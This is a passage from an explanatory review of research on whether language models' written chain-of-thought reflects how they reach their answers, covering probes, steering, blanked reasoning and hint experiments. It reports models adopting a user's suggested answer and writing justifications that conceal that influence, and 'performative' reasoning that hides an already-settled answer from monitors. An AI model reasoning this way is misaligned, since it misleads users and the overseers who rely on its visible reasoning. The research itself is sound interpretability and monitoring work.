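| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The reasoning changed the answer to more than 60% of the algebra problems. On the three sets with the smallest areas, all of them school science questions, it changed less than 10% of the answers. The logic questions were unusual because the reasoning often changed the model's answer without improving overall accuracy.

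Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. After another model changed the 24% in the reasoning to 20%, the first model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The altered step had evidently overridden the original answer, since 7.2% was slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% was. The eight sets of questions ranked in almost the same order on the two tests.

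Shortening the reasoning shows what the model can answer without the written steps, but not what it had already worked out before writing them. A model that computes the whole answer internally when it has to respond immediately might do none of that work in advance when it can write out its reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, up to the same length, to test whether the extra token positions help by themselves. Accuracy did not improve. This may not hold for newer models, since filler text raised the scores of Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro on two-fact questions.

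### Predicting the answer at the last token of the prompt

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the early answer inside the model. They tested five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, on four kinds of yes-or-no question:

- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the bombardment of Iwo Jima
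- whether a statement follows from a few premises, for example about the order of three books on a shelf
- whether an action is socially acceptable
- whether a sentence about sport is plausible

Each prompt included four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers saved the residual stream at that last colon and computed a difference-of-means direction from 500 questions per task. On another 500 questions, they used this direction as a probe to predict the answer the model would give after its reasoning, whether or not that answer was correct. They shuffled the order of the two options so the probe could not succeed by predicting the letter A or B.

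They then tested whether the answers depended on the written reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with three dots. Separately, they had GPT-5 make small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | AUC of the probe | Answers changed by blank reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
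|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

The AUCs for anachronisms and social acceptability are close to perfect, though slightly inflated because they come from the layer that did best on the test questions. The probes were much weaker on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning generally helped the models most. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, solved 65.4% of those questions without written reasoning and 89.6% with it. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out these answers while they write.

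On anachronisms, the smallest Qwen model's activations before the reasoning already reflect whatever leads it to its particular answers, including the wrong ones. The model was right only 67.2% of the time after reasoning, yet the probe predicted its answers from those activations with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that worked out the correct answers by itself would have done far worse, because it would have missed most of the model's mistakes.

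The probe might still be detecting something simple about the words. If a model treats almost any sentence containing "iPhone" as an anachronism, its answers, including the wrong ones, would be easy to predict from the text alone. Cox and colleagues report no text-only baseline. A suitable baseline would be a classifier trained on the words of each question to predict the model's answers rather than the correct ones. If it did nearly as well as the probe, the high AUC would show only that the model's answers are predictable, not that the model had already reached them at the colon.

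### Blank reasoning and misleading reasoning

Blanking the reasoning changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Both exceptions were on sports questions, where blanking changed 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers and 32% of the smallest Qwen model's. Cox and colleagues treat this as direct evidence that most final answers do not depend on the written reasoning.

The results for logical deduction make me doubt that inference. Blanking the reasoning there changed none of the answers from two Qwen models, yet the probes for those models had AUCs of only about 0.7. If the models had already settled on these answers at the colon, the probes should have read them more easily. More likely, the models worked out the answer when the dots forced them to respond, which is the weakness that Lanham's test has too. (The answers could also have been present in a form that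 a linear probe can't read.)

On anachronisms, the early answer was easiest to read and the models could do without the reasoning, but misleading reasoning with false steps changed more than half of the answers in every model. Cox and colleagues say the models form such answers early but hold them "defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn them.

This makes it hard to say what caused the final answer in an ordinary run. Usually the early answer and the written steps agree, and either may be enough to produce the final answer. Removing the steps then changes nothing because the early answer remains, just as removing one attention head may change nothing when another can take over. The steps can still affect the final answer, since different steps would often have led to a different one. Social acceptability fits the definition of rationalization better, because the early answer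 was almost perfectly readable, blank reasoning hardly mattered, and misleading reasoning changed no more than 18% of the answers in four of the five models.

### Pushing a model towards the wrong answer

To test whether the early answer causes the final one, Cox and colleagues steered the models with the direction the probe had found. For questions that a model had answered correctly, they added a multiple of this direction to its residual stream, at one layer and for every token it generated, to push it towards the wrong answer. As a control, they added a random direction of the same length at right angles to the first.

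Pushing along the probe's direction changed more answers than pushing along a random one in every combination of model and task. The difference was largest in the two biggest models, mainly because random pushes affected them less. Strong random pushes changed about half the answers in some cases, as we would expect if the model could no longer follow the question and was guessing.

GPT-5 mini then judged the reasoning that the steered models wrote before their wrong answers. Two types of failure interested the researchers most:

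- **Invented premises:** The model states something false that supports the wrong answer. In one case, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about Messi was plausible.
- **Conclusions that do not follow:** The model states true premises and then contradicts them. One model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit at a stand, then answered that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

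The Messi example looks like rationalization, since the model apparently produced a false fact to justify an answer. But steering may have first changed the model's information about Messi, and the false fact it then wrote may have helped produce the answer. The lime example counts against this second explanation, because the written premises there supported the correct answer and the conclusion changed anyway.

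Cox and colleagues also steered the tokens in which the model stated its answer. This steering could have made the wrong option more likely at that point without affecting any answer the model had formed earlier. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering just before the final answer. If answers still changed after true premises, the direction would have to affect them through something other than the last few words.

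Many of the steered models' errors were less tidy than these examples. The researchers drew a random sample of 200 judgments to check GPT-5 mini's consistency, and the original labels in it were as follows:

| Label | Number |
|---|---|
| False premises, and a conclusion that does not follow from them | 108 |
| False premises that support the conclusion | 47 |
| True premises, and a conclusion that does not follow from them | 40 |
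| Sound reasoning (a mistake by the judge, since every answer was wrong) | 5 |

More than half of the sample therefore had both faults, and this became more common as the researchers steered the model more strongly. One such response, about whether it is appropriate to wish that you were disabled, contained the invented word "choyevness". General damage to the model can produce text like this, but it is less likely to produce coherent false premises that happen to support the steered answer. Cox and colleagues rely on those coherent cases to argue that the models could still reason. GPT-5 mini gave the same label on a second run 81.5% of the time.

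It is also unclear whether the direction represents an answer. When the researchers applied the logit lens to it, many of the top tokens were meaningless, but others were words such as "impossible", "inappropriate" and "contradictory". They think the direction represents a general concept, such as implausibility, which amounts to an answer when the question is whether something is plausible. A model could represent that concept at the colon as one consideration among several and still reach its answer during the written reasoning.

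The results were much weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before it answers. The probes had considerably lower AUCs than in the chat models on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC was above 0.9. Steering along the probe's direction had a negligible effect compared with random directions, even on anachronisms, although the probe could predict the likely answer early on that task. Cox and colleagues suggest that training rewards such models for using their written reasoning, so the final answer depends more on the text. They also acknowledge that their steering method may not suit these models.

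### Arithmetic answers that form during the writing

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about a different kind of question. They tested nine open models on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples showed the models how to write out the reasoning, first restating the equations and then solving them step by step (for this problem, B = 5, A = 1 + 5, A = 6). Almost all the models solved these problems nearly every time.

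The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every token position and layer. The probes had to choose among ten possible digits rather than between yes and no. Each probe's training and test data had no sums in common, so a probe that had learned the answer to 2 + 3 could not reuse it in testing.

Before Qwen2.5-7B began its written reasoning, the best probe read the final answer, A, correctly 17.9% of the time. This is probably no better than always guessing the most common digit, because the best probes for five of the other models all scored exactly 17.8%. The best probe for B, which takes only one addition to compute, reached 50.5%. During the written reasoning, probes could read both values almost perfectly.

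Even the 50.5% may not mean that the model had worked out B in half of the cases, because a linear probe can add two numbers itself, including pairs it was not trained on. One version of the problem included a control, a third equation such as C = 4 + 5 that did not affect the answer. Before the reasoning began, probes read C (43.7%) about as well as B (47.7%). During the reasoning, accuracy reached 100% for B and at most 23.7% for C. Whether the model needed a value therefore made little difference to probe accuracy until the reasoning began.

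The researchers next used activation patching, one equation and four layers at a time, to see which part of the text the final answer depended on. Patching parts of the written reasoning could change the output to the other problem's answer, but patching the question had little effect. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", it relied on the "B = 5" it had just written, not on the earlier "B = 2 + 3". It apparently copied the 5 from its own text instead of recalling the sum or computing it again.

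These results don't meet the first condition for rationalization, because there was no sign of an early final answer. The patching is somewhat less decisive than it looks, because Kudo and colleagues kept the written reasoning fixed while they patched the question, so the model could still use the correct steps for the original problem. The experiment shows that the model follows the written steps when it has them, but it didn't test whether activations from the question shape which steps the model writes. The researchers say that this was outside their scope.

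Qwen2.5-7B still got 77.8% of the same type of problem right without any written steps, although the best probe could read the answer before the output began only 40.8% of the time. The model seems to do much of the unwritten work when it has to produce the answer. A researcher who only removed the reasoning would see that most answers were still correct and might wrongly conclude that the model normally has them before the written reasoning begins.

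In an earlier version of this research, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) wrote that models systematically solve simple subproblems while reading the question and then do not reuse the results. They also described B as already computed before the reasoning begins, although their table gave the same accuracy of about 50%. The published version drops this claim and reports only a modest rise in accuracy near the end of the question. This weaker wording suits the evidence better, given how well the probes could read the irrelevant C. Both versions conclude that the models form the final answer as they write.

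Kudo and colleagues see no real conflict between their results and an earlier report of Cox's experiments. Most of Cox's tasks need only factual knowledge or common sense, which a model can apply without writing anything. On logical deduction, the task most like theirs, Cox's probes also performed poorly. This explanation is sensible, but the numbers aren't directly comparable, because an AUC for two possible answers and an accuracy for ten digits measure different things. The arithmetic prompts also forced the models to follow a fixed sequence of steps that Cox's prompts only suggested.

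### Working backwards from a hint

Sometimes the early answer comes from the user. The Anthropic researchers who studied the Dallas question also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round the result down. The model could not calculate that cosine, but the user said in the prompt that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and confirmed the user's answer.

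The researchers traced the 0.8 to two sets of features, one for the user's suggested answer of 4 and one for the coming multiplication by 5. Together these favoured 0.8, the number that would lead to 4. The written steps run forwards and don't show that the model worked backwards from the user's answer.

The condition about written steps needs some care, because a step can count as a cause of the answer even when the model chose the step to produce that answer. In this case, the model chose 0.8 to reach the suggested answer of 4. Once the 0.8 is on the page, the model may well use it to get 4, and changing it to 0.6 might change the final answer. To detect this rationalization, researchers have to change the suggested answer and see whether the intermediate steps change with it. In a real calculation, the cosine would stay the same whatever the user suggested.

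The model took the early answer here from the prompt, so it neither recalled nor computed it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied similar cases on a larger scale, using multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option. Models sometimes switched to that option and wrote a justification that did not mention the hint. Probes on the residual stream could predict this before the models had written any reasoning. The models may have adopted the suggested answer early, but the probes may instead have detected which questions were hard enough for a hint to matter.

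Researchers often measure how faithful written reasoning is by counting how often a model follows a hint without mentioning it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this method overstates unfaithfulness, because an explanation can omit one influence and still include steps that the answer depended on. An unmentioned hint therefore doesn't prove rationalization. The circuit behind the 0.8 is stronger evidence because it shows how the hint determined a particular step.

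### Whether the early answer was recalled

A model that has the correct answer before it writes any reasoning may have recalled it or silently computed it, as the table of early and late answers in the first section shows. The tests described so far in this section cannot distinguish these cases, but changing the question can help. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* did this for grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages, with three models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

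The researchers selected problems that a model could solve in at least one of ten attempts without any written reasoning. They then changed one number in each problem so that the old answer should be wrong, and separately reworded the problems without changing the numbers. Keeping the old answer after the first change, or failing after the second, would point to memory. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model in English:

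| Test | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One number changed: gave the old answer | 32% | 20% |
| Reworded: gave the correct answer | 81% | 99% |

The researchers conclude that the models memorized some answers but mostly computed them. The 32% is an upper limit on recall, because about 10% of the edited problems had the same answer as before. The model also gave the old answer to 20% of the edited problems when it could write out its reasoning, which suggests that many of the matches had other causes. A rough estimate of the share that depended on memory is closer to 12 percentage points, the difference between 32% and 20%.

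The evidence for computation is weaker than the evidence against widespread recall. The test with changed numbers counts how often a model gave the old answer, not how often it got the new one right, so a model that output a random number after the edit would pass. Repeated guessing could also look like recall. In Swahili, the smallest model gave the old answer to 52% of the edited problems, compared with 31% in English. It is unlikely to have memorized more problems in Swahili, so some of these matches may be common small numbers that it guessed both times. Scoring the new answers would help with both weaknesses.

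The same approach would help explain the early answers on Cox's yes-or-no tasks. To recognize that an iPhone does not belong at Iwo Jima, a model could recall when the battle took place and when iPhones existed, then compare the dates. This would be a silent computation based on recalled facts. Or it could associate the word "iPhone" with anachronisms. Replacing the battle with an event from 2015 would distinguish the two explanations. The probe's reading at the colon should switch from yes to no if the model compares dates, but stay the same if it relies on the word.

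## How the answer settles during long written reasoning

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and the answer may settle at any point. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer through whole responses. On fairly easy exam questions, they could often read it from the model's activations before the reasoning began. On harder questions, it became readable gradually. They suggest that the easy questions mostly need recall, but measuring when a model has an answer doesn't establish how it reached that answer.

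### Three ways to find the current answer

The study used DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Every question had four options. At many points in each response, the researchers tried to predict which option the model would eventually choose, whether or not it was correct.

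| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | One layer's activations for all the text so far | A probability for each option | The probe may combine information that the model has not combined |
| Forced answer | The text so far, followed by the opening of an answer | The model's own probability for each option | The model may work out an answer only because it has to respond |
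| Monitor | The text so far, read by another model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | An option, or "N/A" if the text does not favour one | The monitor can't detect an answer that the text does not reveal |

An attention probe reads many positions at once. In its simplest form, it learns a vector $q$ that scores the activation $h_t$ at every position $t$, then takes a weighted average:

$$\bar h = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q^\top h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q^\top h_s}}$$

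A linear classifier then predicts the option from $\bar h$. The researchers trained these probes on responses cut off at random points, so they would work at any stage of the reasoning.

On R1's MMLU-Redux responses, the best attention probe was right 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions. A linear probe that saw only one token's activation was right 31.9% of the time, when chance was about 28%. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't keep its answer available at every token. As with Othello-GPT, the linear probe failed because of how the researchers had looked for the information, even though the model had it.

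The researchers also trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2%. They take this as evidence that their probes don't work out the answers themselves, although any probe would fail such a test on new questions. Stronger evidence is that the probe trained on MMLU-Redux reached 67.8% on GPQA-Diamond without further training, and that the forced answers on the easier questions were also accurate from the beginning.

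### The gap between two slopes

The researchers call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing it. To measure this, they plotted the accuracy of each method against the position in the response. They fitted a smooth curve to each plot, compared the slopes at intervals of 5% of the response, and averaged the differences:

$$\text{performativity} = \left|\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}\right|$$

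Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 100% over a response, while the monitor's rises from 20% to 100%. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so the gap between them is 0.6. Here the text gradually reveals an answer that the probe could read almost from the start. If both rise at the same rate, the gap is 0, which the researchers interpret as genuine reasoning.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
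|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between the two sets of questions is large for R1. It is smaller for GPT-OSS, whose reasoning scored about half as high on the harder questions as on the easier ones.

The gap compares slopes, so it can be low even when the probe is well ahead of the monitor. If the probe's accuracy rose from 40% to 90% while the monitor's rose from 10% to 60%, the slopes would be identical and the gap would be 0, although the probe was 30 points ahead throughout. The monitor's instructions also matter, because they told it not to solve the question itself, to treat a discussion of the options as neutral, and to reply "N/A" rather than guess early. A monitor allowed to guess earlier might have closed some of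 the gap on easy questions, where a few words can reveal the answer.

The researchers also compared R1 with four smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on its outputs. On MMLU-Redux, the probe could generally decode the final answer earlier in larger models. In the smallest, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose mainly in the second half of the reasoning. So how performative the reasoning is seems to depend on how hard the question is for that model.

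### Changes of mind

If a model has already settled on an answer, phrases such as "Wait, that's wrong" may be for show. Boppana and colleagues used the monitor to mark the steps where a model corrected itself, had a sudden insight or reconsidered. They then separated out the responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout.

| Model (MMLU-Redux) | Responses with high confidence throughout | Changes of course per 100 steps in those responses | Changes of course per 100 steps in the others |
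|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 of 522 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS | 124 of 514 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

Changes of course were therefore about twice as common when the model was less confident. This supports the view that many of them reflect real uncertainty, but the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts is too strong, because the confident responses also contained many of them. The timing of these changes was also not reliably linked to shifts in the probe's reading. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a shift as at other times, but this pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. Results also changed with the window size and the definition of a shift.

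The probe was good enough to use for stopping a model early. When the researchers cut R1 off as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's answer, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, with a threshold of 80%, they saved 50% of the tokens and again kept 97% of the accuracy. The abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30%, respectively. Most of the later text was evidently unnecessary for choosing the right option.

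Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) examined that later text more closely in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They gave three models mathematics, logic and GPQA-Diamond questions, cut off the reasoning after every sentence, and forced an answer each time. They kept only responses in which the model needed its reasoning to get from a wrong answer to a confident one.

The answer usually settled abruptly. In GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to MATH-500 problems, the most important sentence typically raised the model's confidence 4.6 times as much as the second most important. The researchers call this sentence the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS after 43% to 68%. Both models then kept hedging and rechecking, but this had little effect on the answer they gave when made to stop reasoning and answer.

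To test the two parts of the reasoning, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in GPT-OSS's solutions to competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. The same change after the boundary left 95% of answers intact. But when the researchers altered the first part, they also deleted everything after it, so the model had no chance to find the mistake by rechecking. When they altered the second part, the correct first part was still there. Changing half of the later numbers changed 28% of answers, so the later text could still affect the result.

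Boppana and colleagues stress the difficulty of the question in explaining when an answer settles, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more. They may disagree partly because Scalena's team excluded questions a model could answer without reasoning, which are the ones most likely to produce the early answers in Boppana's easy set. The two teams can both be right about changes of mind. Scalena's team also found confident guesses that the models later abandoned, nearly all of them before the boundary, so doubts may be real early in a response and make little difference later.

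Some developers may prefer to remove the steps a model writes after its answer has settled. *Drop the Act* (2026) describes a training method that uses a fixed probe to look for these steps and rewards the model for leaving them out. This shortens the reasoning but does not show how the model reached the answer.

### How the influence of a step changes along the chain

Ordinary damage to a written step can also be graded, rather than counted only when the answer changes. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) put an error in one step, deleted all the later steps, and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. The margin, LD, is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other token, divided by a constant that makes models comparable. The score is

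$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

If an error reduces the margin from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If the margin instead rises to 6, the score is −50, which means the model became more confident of the correct answer after reading the error.

The researchers tested three models on 100 examples from each of three tasks. They call the step with the highest average score the reasoning horizon. The table covers GSM8K and PrOntoQA, which has logic puzzles about invented categories such as wumpuses.

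| Model | GSM8K, average score | GSM8K, horizon (of 8 steps) | PrOntoQA, average score | PrOntoQA, horizon (of 16 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7 | 6 | 20.6 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 96.1 | 5 | 84.3 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.5 | 6 | −52.5 | 11 |

Ye and colleagues report that the horizon consistently falls at 70% to 85% of the chain and that later steps contribute little or even do harm. Their own figures are more varied. On PrOntoQA, two of the three models reached their horizon at the last step, so there were no later steps whose influence could decline. Deleting the later steps also makes the scores hard to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that a low score may mean either that a step has little influence or that the steps before it were already enough.

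Gemma got 99% of the PrOntoQA puzzles right and became more confident after errors were inserted into its reasoning, so the paper describes that reasoning as post-hoc rationalization. The result is suggestive, but the deletion alone might have raised Gemma's confidence. A comparison with the same deletion and no error would help test this. The wording of the errors might also have raised its confidence. One error changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the "No" could push the model towards "False", which is sometimes the correct answer.

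If Gemma did have these answers early, it probably didn't recall them, because the puzzles concern made-up creatures and rules. It would have had to combine the rules without writing out the steps, or find a pattern that revealed the answer.

### Whether the easy questions were recalled

Boppana and colleagues write that the difference between their two sets of questions is "likely because" MMLU mainly requires recall, whereas GPQA-Diamond requires several steps. This is a judgment about the questions; they did not look for a stored association inside R1 or show that the model reached the answers without intermediate results.

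MMLU contains mathematics as well as history, so some of the early answers may have been quick computations. The results for different model sizes don't show whether the answers were recalled or computed. The researchers attribute larger models' earlier answers to their larger store of facts, but larger models may also be able to do more silent computation. That possibility is becoming more relevant, because *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

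The timing is weak evidence of whether R1 recalled or computed an answer. For example, one question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% from the first step, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The model probably recalled the answer, because the question requires little computation.

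The other question asked what Python 3 prints for a line of code written in the style of Python 2. The probe's reading at first pointed to the Python 2 result, with growing confidence. At step 38, the model wrote about a difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's reading switched to another option. The researchers present this as genuine reasoning, and it was in the sense that the writing and the answer changed together, but a remembered fact about Python caused the change.

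Researchers could test this better by changing numbers or replacing intermediate results, as in the tests on arithmetic and two-fact questions, and then grouping the MMLU questions by how the model answers them instead of by subject.

### Writing that helps a model remember

*Thinking to Recall* by Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) shows that a model may be recalling an answer rather than computing it, even if it gets the question right only after writing out its reasoning. They used models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, and asked 1,000 questions from each of two sets of mostly simple factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Typical questions ask for the author of a book or the year of an event, so there is usually nothing to work out.

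They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. This can reveal answers that a model has stored but rarely produces. If an answer has a 2% chance on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions labeled as needing several steps or reasoning did not benefit more than simple ones, though few questions had those labels. Because attempts can succeed by luck, the researchers limited EntityQuestions to questions whose answers are hard to guess, such as names of authors and spouses.

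One reason for the improvement is that the model gets more tokens to work with. To isolate this effect, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. These are the accuracies for a single attempt:

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None (reasoning off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
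| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The comparison is approximate because the last row excludes a few questions, but meaningless text seems to have produced most of the gain for a single attempt. Some of that gain could come from the model doing better in reasoning mode. To check, the researchers wrote "Let me think." only once, which kept the model in that mode but removed most of the tokens. The model did consistently worse than with the repeated version.

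Longer dummy text improved performance on SimpleQA-Verified up to about 2,048 tokens, after which performance declined. No length matched real reasoning on a measure that gave most weight to results over many attempts. Lanham's rows of dots had not helped an older model, so the ability to use meaningless text probably depends on how a model was trained.

The content of the reasoning accounts for much of the rest. The reasoning often listed facts related to the question, and the researchers suspected that these made the answer easier to retrieve, much as thinking of one thing reminds people of another. They extracted the facts from each response, removed any that restated the question or gave its answer, and gave the remaining facts to the model with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with dummy text of similar length. It still did better when a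 stricter filter removed every fact that mentioned the answer.

In one case, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed all ten and answered correctly. When the researchers supplied only the facts that didn't reveal the answer, the model still named the right king, but with dummy text it named the seventh. The name has to come from memory, but finding it by going through the first nine kings also involves some counting. A model can evidently combine recall and computation even to answer a question about one fact.

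The facts a model writes may also be wrong. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of responses containing only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 32.2% of those with at least one false fact. Harder questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues compared responses to the same question. They plotted the accuracy of responses with false facts against the accuracy of those without, and the fitted line had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because some points were based on as few as ten responses, and random variation in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line. Deliberately inserting false facts would be a more direct test.

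In these experiments, the written reasoning was neither a post-hoc rationalization nor a derivation, though it did help cause the answer. So when a model fails without its written reasoning, the missing text may have provided a calculation, a reminder or just room for more computation.

### Scoring memorization one token at a time

A long chain of reasoning can include recalled facts, computed results and familiar phrases, so a single label for the whole chain may be misleading. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each token by how closely the model's predictions follow the frequencies in its training data. The study used OLMo 2 13B because its training data is public and searchable.

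For a given token, they take the 20 candidates that the model considers most likely and look up how often each one follows the preceding words $w$ in the training data. The local score is the rank correlation between these frequencies and the model's probabilities:

$$\text{STIM}_{\text{local}} = \rho\Big(\{P(x_i \mid \text{context})\}_{i=1}^{20},\ \{f(w, x_i)\}_{i=1}^{20}\Big)$$

A score near 1 means the model ranks the candidates almost in order of frequency. Two similar scores use how often each candidate appears with important words from the question or the model's earlier output. The highest of the three scores is taken to indicate the main source of memorization.

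In one example, the model had to count how often "pitanga" occurred in a list of fruit. It went through the list item by item, then wrote the wrong total, 5. The local score for that token was 0.81, compared with 0.03 for the words of the question. The model had apparently followed the word "appearing" with a common number instead of using its count.

Li and colleagues applied the method to the first faulty step in wrong solutions, using GPT-4o to identify the wrong tokens. Across four tasks, the local score was the highest of the three scores for 44% to 67% of wrong tokens. At least one wrong token was among the three highest-scoring tokens in 56.6% of the steps, compared with 38.4% if the tokens were ranked at random. The scores therefore help modestly in finding errors.

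They are less useful for identifying recall. A high score shows that the model's preferences match common patterns in its training data, which would also happen if it correctly computed a result that is common in text. Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on familiar problems, but lower scores on problems with unusual numbers or formats. The wrong 5 was closer to a guess based on the last few words, and was not a stored answer to the question about fruit.

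To help separate these cases, a researcher could change an earlier line of the working so that a different total follows, but keep the words just before the total the same. If the model still writes 5, it is probably following the phrase. If it writes the new total, it is using its count, however common that number is in the training data.
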